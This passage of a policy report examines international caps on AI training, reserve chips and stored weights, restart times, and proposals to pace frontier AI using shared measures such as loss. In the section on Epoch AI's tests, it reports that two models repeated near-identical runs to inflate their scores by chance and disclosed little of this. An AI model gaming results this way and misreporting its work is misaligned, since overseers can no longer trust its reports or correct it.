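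*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change in pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how one analyzes the tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

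Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from better methods and more compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power for experiments is growing no faster than before, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements are found first. She considers the estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

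Another possible explanation for Anthropic's faster pace is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much with research. OpenAI's gain came from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later.

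If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up came from a training method that other developers can use, so it might not give Anthropic's country a lasting advantage in a restart. If METR is right, the speed-up came largely from having better models to help with research, so whoever kept the best models would restart fastest. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

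*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a whole research project by themselves. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better technique for the later stages of training. The models had no internet access and had never seen the recent human technique that Epoch AI used for comparison. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 made no useful improvement.

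Both models also repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would raise their scores, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their reports. Newer models that had apparently learned about the human technique during training still could not match its result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains difficult even for a model that has learned about it.

Agents had similar trouble in both case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In each, they had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the main question of an unpublished paper. They completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

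These tests suggest that a government couldn't yet dismiss its researchers and expect AI to revive large-scale training from written instructions. They also show that a government restarting in a hurry might trust its models' reports and wrongly believe that a poor method was working. The results are compatible with METR's finding, as reported in the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. For now, it mainly speeds up skilled people. Owen and Bye stress that the models are improving exceptionally fast, so this could change during a cap of even a year or two.

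METR did not estimate restart times, so the next table assumes, for illustration, that a country without AI help needs 120 days of work before and after the main run, and that AI help halves that time.

| Restart with 100,000 chips | Work before and after | Main run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the size of Grok 4's, no AI help | 120 days | 120 days | 240 days |
| Run the size of Grok 4's, with AI help | 60 days | 120 days | 180 days |
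| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP, no AI help | 120 days | 23 days | 143 days |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with AI help | 60 days | 23 days | 83 days |

Two countries with identical chips and equally efficient methods could therefore finish 60 days apart because one had a better research assistant. The first and last rows differ by 157 days.

These examples may overstate how much faster methods would become during a cap. Anthropic was adding compute while METR studied it, and a cap would stop its large experiments. The economist-style objection to rapid AI progress is that faster researchers will soon run short of chips for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest versions of this objection but the shortage could still come later. He also notes that some methods may appear only when developers train at larger scale. If so, developers could not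 discover them under a cap, and a country that resumed training might make several advances in quick succession. Its rivals would have little idea in advance how quickly its AI would improve.

### Five ways to design a reserve

The parties could choose how ready their reserves are and who controls them. No one has tested any of these designs, and the ratings below are rough judgments based on the examples in this report.

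| Design | Effect on cheating | Effect on racing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready reserve | Deters best when inspectors miss the start | Makes a race most likely | Leaves little time to negotiate |
| Slow reserve, with equal delays | Deters well when inspectors notice early | Gives governments time to stop | Hidden chips escape the delay |
| Chips spread among countries under joint custody | Deters seizure, but not hidden projects | Makes a restart conspicuous | Most chips remain outside custody |
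| Stored weights held by a third party | Offers a quick but limited response | Reduces the need for new training | Someone may have kept a copy |
| No reserve, with weights destroyed | Relies on inspections and penalties | Makes a race slowest | Offers no quick response |

Suppose both countries keep reserves that can restart in 83 days instead of 240. If nobody notices the cheating until the model is in use, and the rival then takes 30 days to decide, the cheater's lead is 113 days instead of 270. But if inspectors notice on day 30, the rival has only 53 days before the cheater finishes, instead of 210. As with nuclear reserves, readiness helps most when inspections are poor, though it also makes each government more afraid of waiting.

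**A slow reserve.** With the 90-day locks described earlier, other countries would have warning if a country tried to break out with its own reserve chips. But a cheater with enough hidden chips would avoid the delay, while its honest rival would have to wait. In the earlier example of a 240-day restart that inspectors detect on day 30, the wait would increase the cheater's lead from 60 days to 150.

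The rival could limit the damage by asking for its chips as soon as it became suspicious and cancelling the request if the suspicion proved false, but countries would then send many more alarming signals. A slow reserve is still better than a ready one if inspectors can find large hidden groups of chips. If they can't, the delay mostly hurts the countries that declared their chips honestly.

The parties could hold their reserve chips in joint custody and spread them among countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for nuclear plants. Suppose five countries each host 20,000 chips, with foreign staff at every site. A government that seized the chips on its territory would need about 116 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other hosts could take control of theirs as soon as they learned of the seizure.

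This should discourage seizures, and foreign staff might be able to disable the chips before losing control of them. But 20,000 chips are few compared with the millions that the United States and China would still be using commercially, and either country could divert those instead of seizing the reserve. Joint custody would therefore have to cover a far larger share of the world's chips or be combined with reliable inspections of ordinary data centers.

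A neutral country or an international body could hold the encrypted weights of the best models trained before the cap and release them to the victims of a breach. The victims could then immediately use a model that developers had already tested, without starting a dangerous training run. The parties could split the decryption key among several custodians to guard against theft or a bad decision.

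But the stored model would be weaker than whatever the cheater had trained, and it would seem less adequate every year. The arrangement also works only if the parties give up their own copies. Nobody could verify this, so a suspicious government would keep a copy and expect its rival to do the same.

The parties could instead keep no reserve, destroying the weights of their most advanced models and scattering or scrapping much of the hardware. Judging by the cybersecurity results, deleting the weights might set everyone back only six or seven months, to the level of the best public models. Scrapping chips would cause a longer delay but would greatly harm the people and businesses that use AI.

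Under this arrangement, governments would be further from resuming training when a race began, and none would have a large stock of chips ready to use. However, the victims of a successful secret project would be worse off, because they would need a long time to respond. This is the best design if the main danger is that any new training could produce an uncontrollable AI. A government that mainly feared domination by a rival would have good reason to insist on some form of reserve.

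### Staged resumption and withdrawal

The rules for ending a cap could start a race. If a cap expired on a known date, each party would want its chips connected and its data ready by then. One 2026 proposal, based on a survey of existing international agreements, is meant to avoid this. The parties would set up a new organization at the start and limit AI development for a fixed period. After that period, the organization would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue.

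This would give researchers time to learn what the conditions should be. The parties would still compete to influence the organization, and a country with a well-maintained reserve might argue that the conditions had already been met. If the organization announced its decisions well in advance, governments could plan a joint restart, but they could also start preparing for a race.

The same proposal would let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, much as O'Hanlon's rules for a nuclear ban would. A loose exception would let parties withdraw in any serious crisis, while a very strict one might encourage them to prepare in secret.

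The rules on what other parties may do during a notice period matter as much as its length. Suppose a country gives four months' notice and the others can finish a model in 83 days. If they may begin training at once, they can finish 37 days before the country that gave notice can legally start. That would discourage honest withdrawal and make cheating more attractive. If they may only prepare until the notice period ends, all parties can start at the same time. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the others would have less reason to train at all, because the departing country must first give up its large groups of chips.

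The parties could also resume in stages. They might raise the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁵, test the resulting models, and consider 10²⁶ only after the tests. With a hundred thousand chips, a 10²⁵ run would take about two days and a 10²⁶ run about 23, so most of each stage would go to preparation and testing. If a party broke the cap, the others might be allowed to match its level but not exceed it until inspectors had established whether the violator had stopped. This would give governments an option between doing nothing and training the most powerful model they could.

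Staged responses require an agreed way to tell which stage a party has reached, and FLOP becomes a worse measure of the stage as methods improve.

### Pacing by agreed limits

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control how fast it advances. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thought establishing shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify this.

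The measure is perplexity, or the closely related pretraining loss. It is lower when a model predicts text better after the first stage of training. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman feared that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it far exceeded human understanding.

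Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published loss measurements for Anthropic's own models, but saw three drawbacks in setting a limit on loss. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, summarizes them: loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

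Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A country could therefore obey a limit on loss while steadily improving its models and moving closer to a forbidden one. Companies also measure loss with their own software, so inspectors could compare trends across companies but not the actual numbers. They therefore could not use those numbers to show that two countries had equal reserves.

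These are all proposals for pacing, and none sets aside capacity for responding to a violation. But a reserve would need some of the same measurements, especially if the parties wanted to resume training in stages. Kaplan would combine several, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last would help governments estimate each other's restart times, but Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence on it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A rival government would want that information both to estimate restart times and to speed up its own development.

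IFP wants the United States and China to use their existing talks on AI to draw up guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. It also recommends building a data center whose activities outsiders can fully verify. Both measures would help inspectors of a reserve. But IFP would also tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. Chinese negotiators would have to decide whether to accept inspections from a government trying to make China's restart slower than its own.
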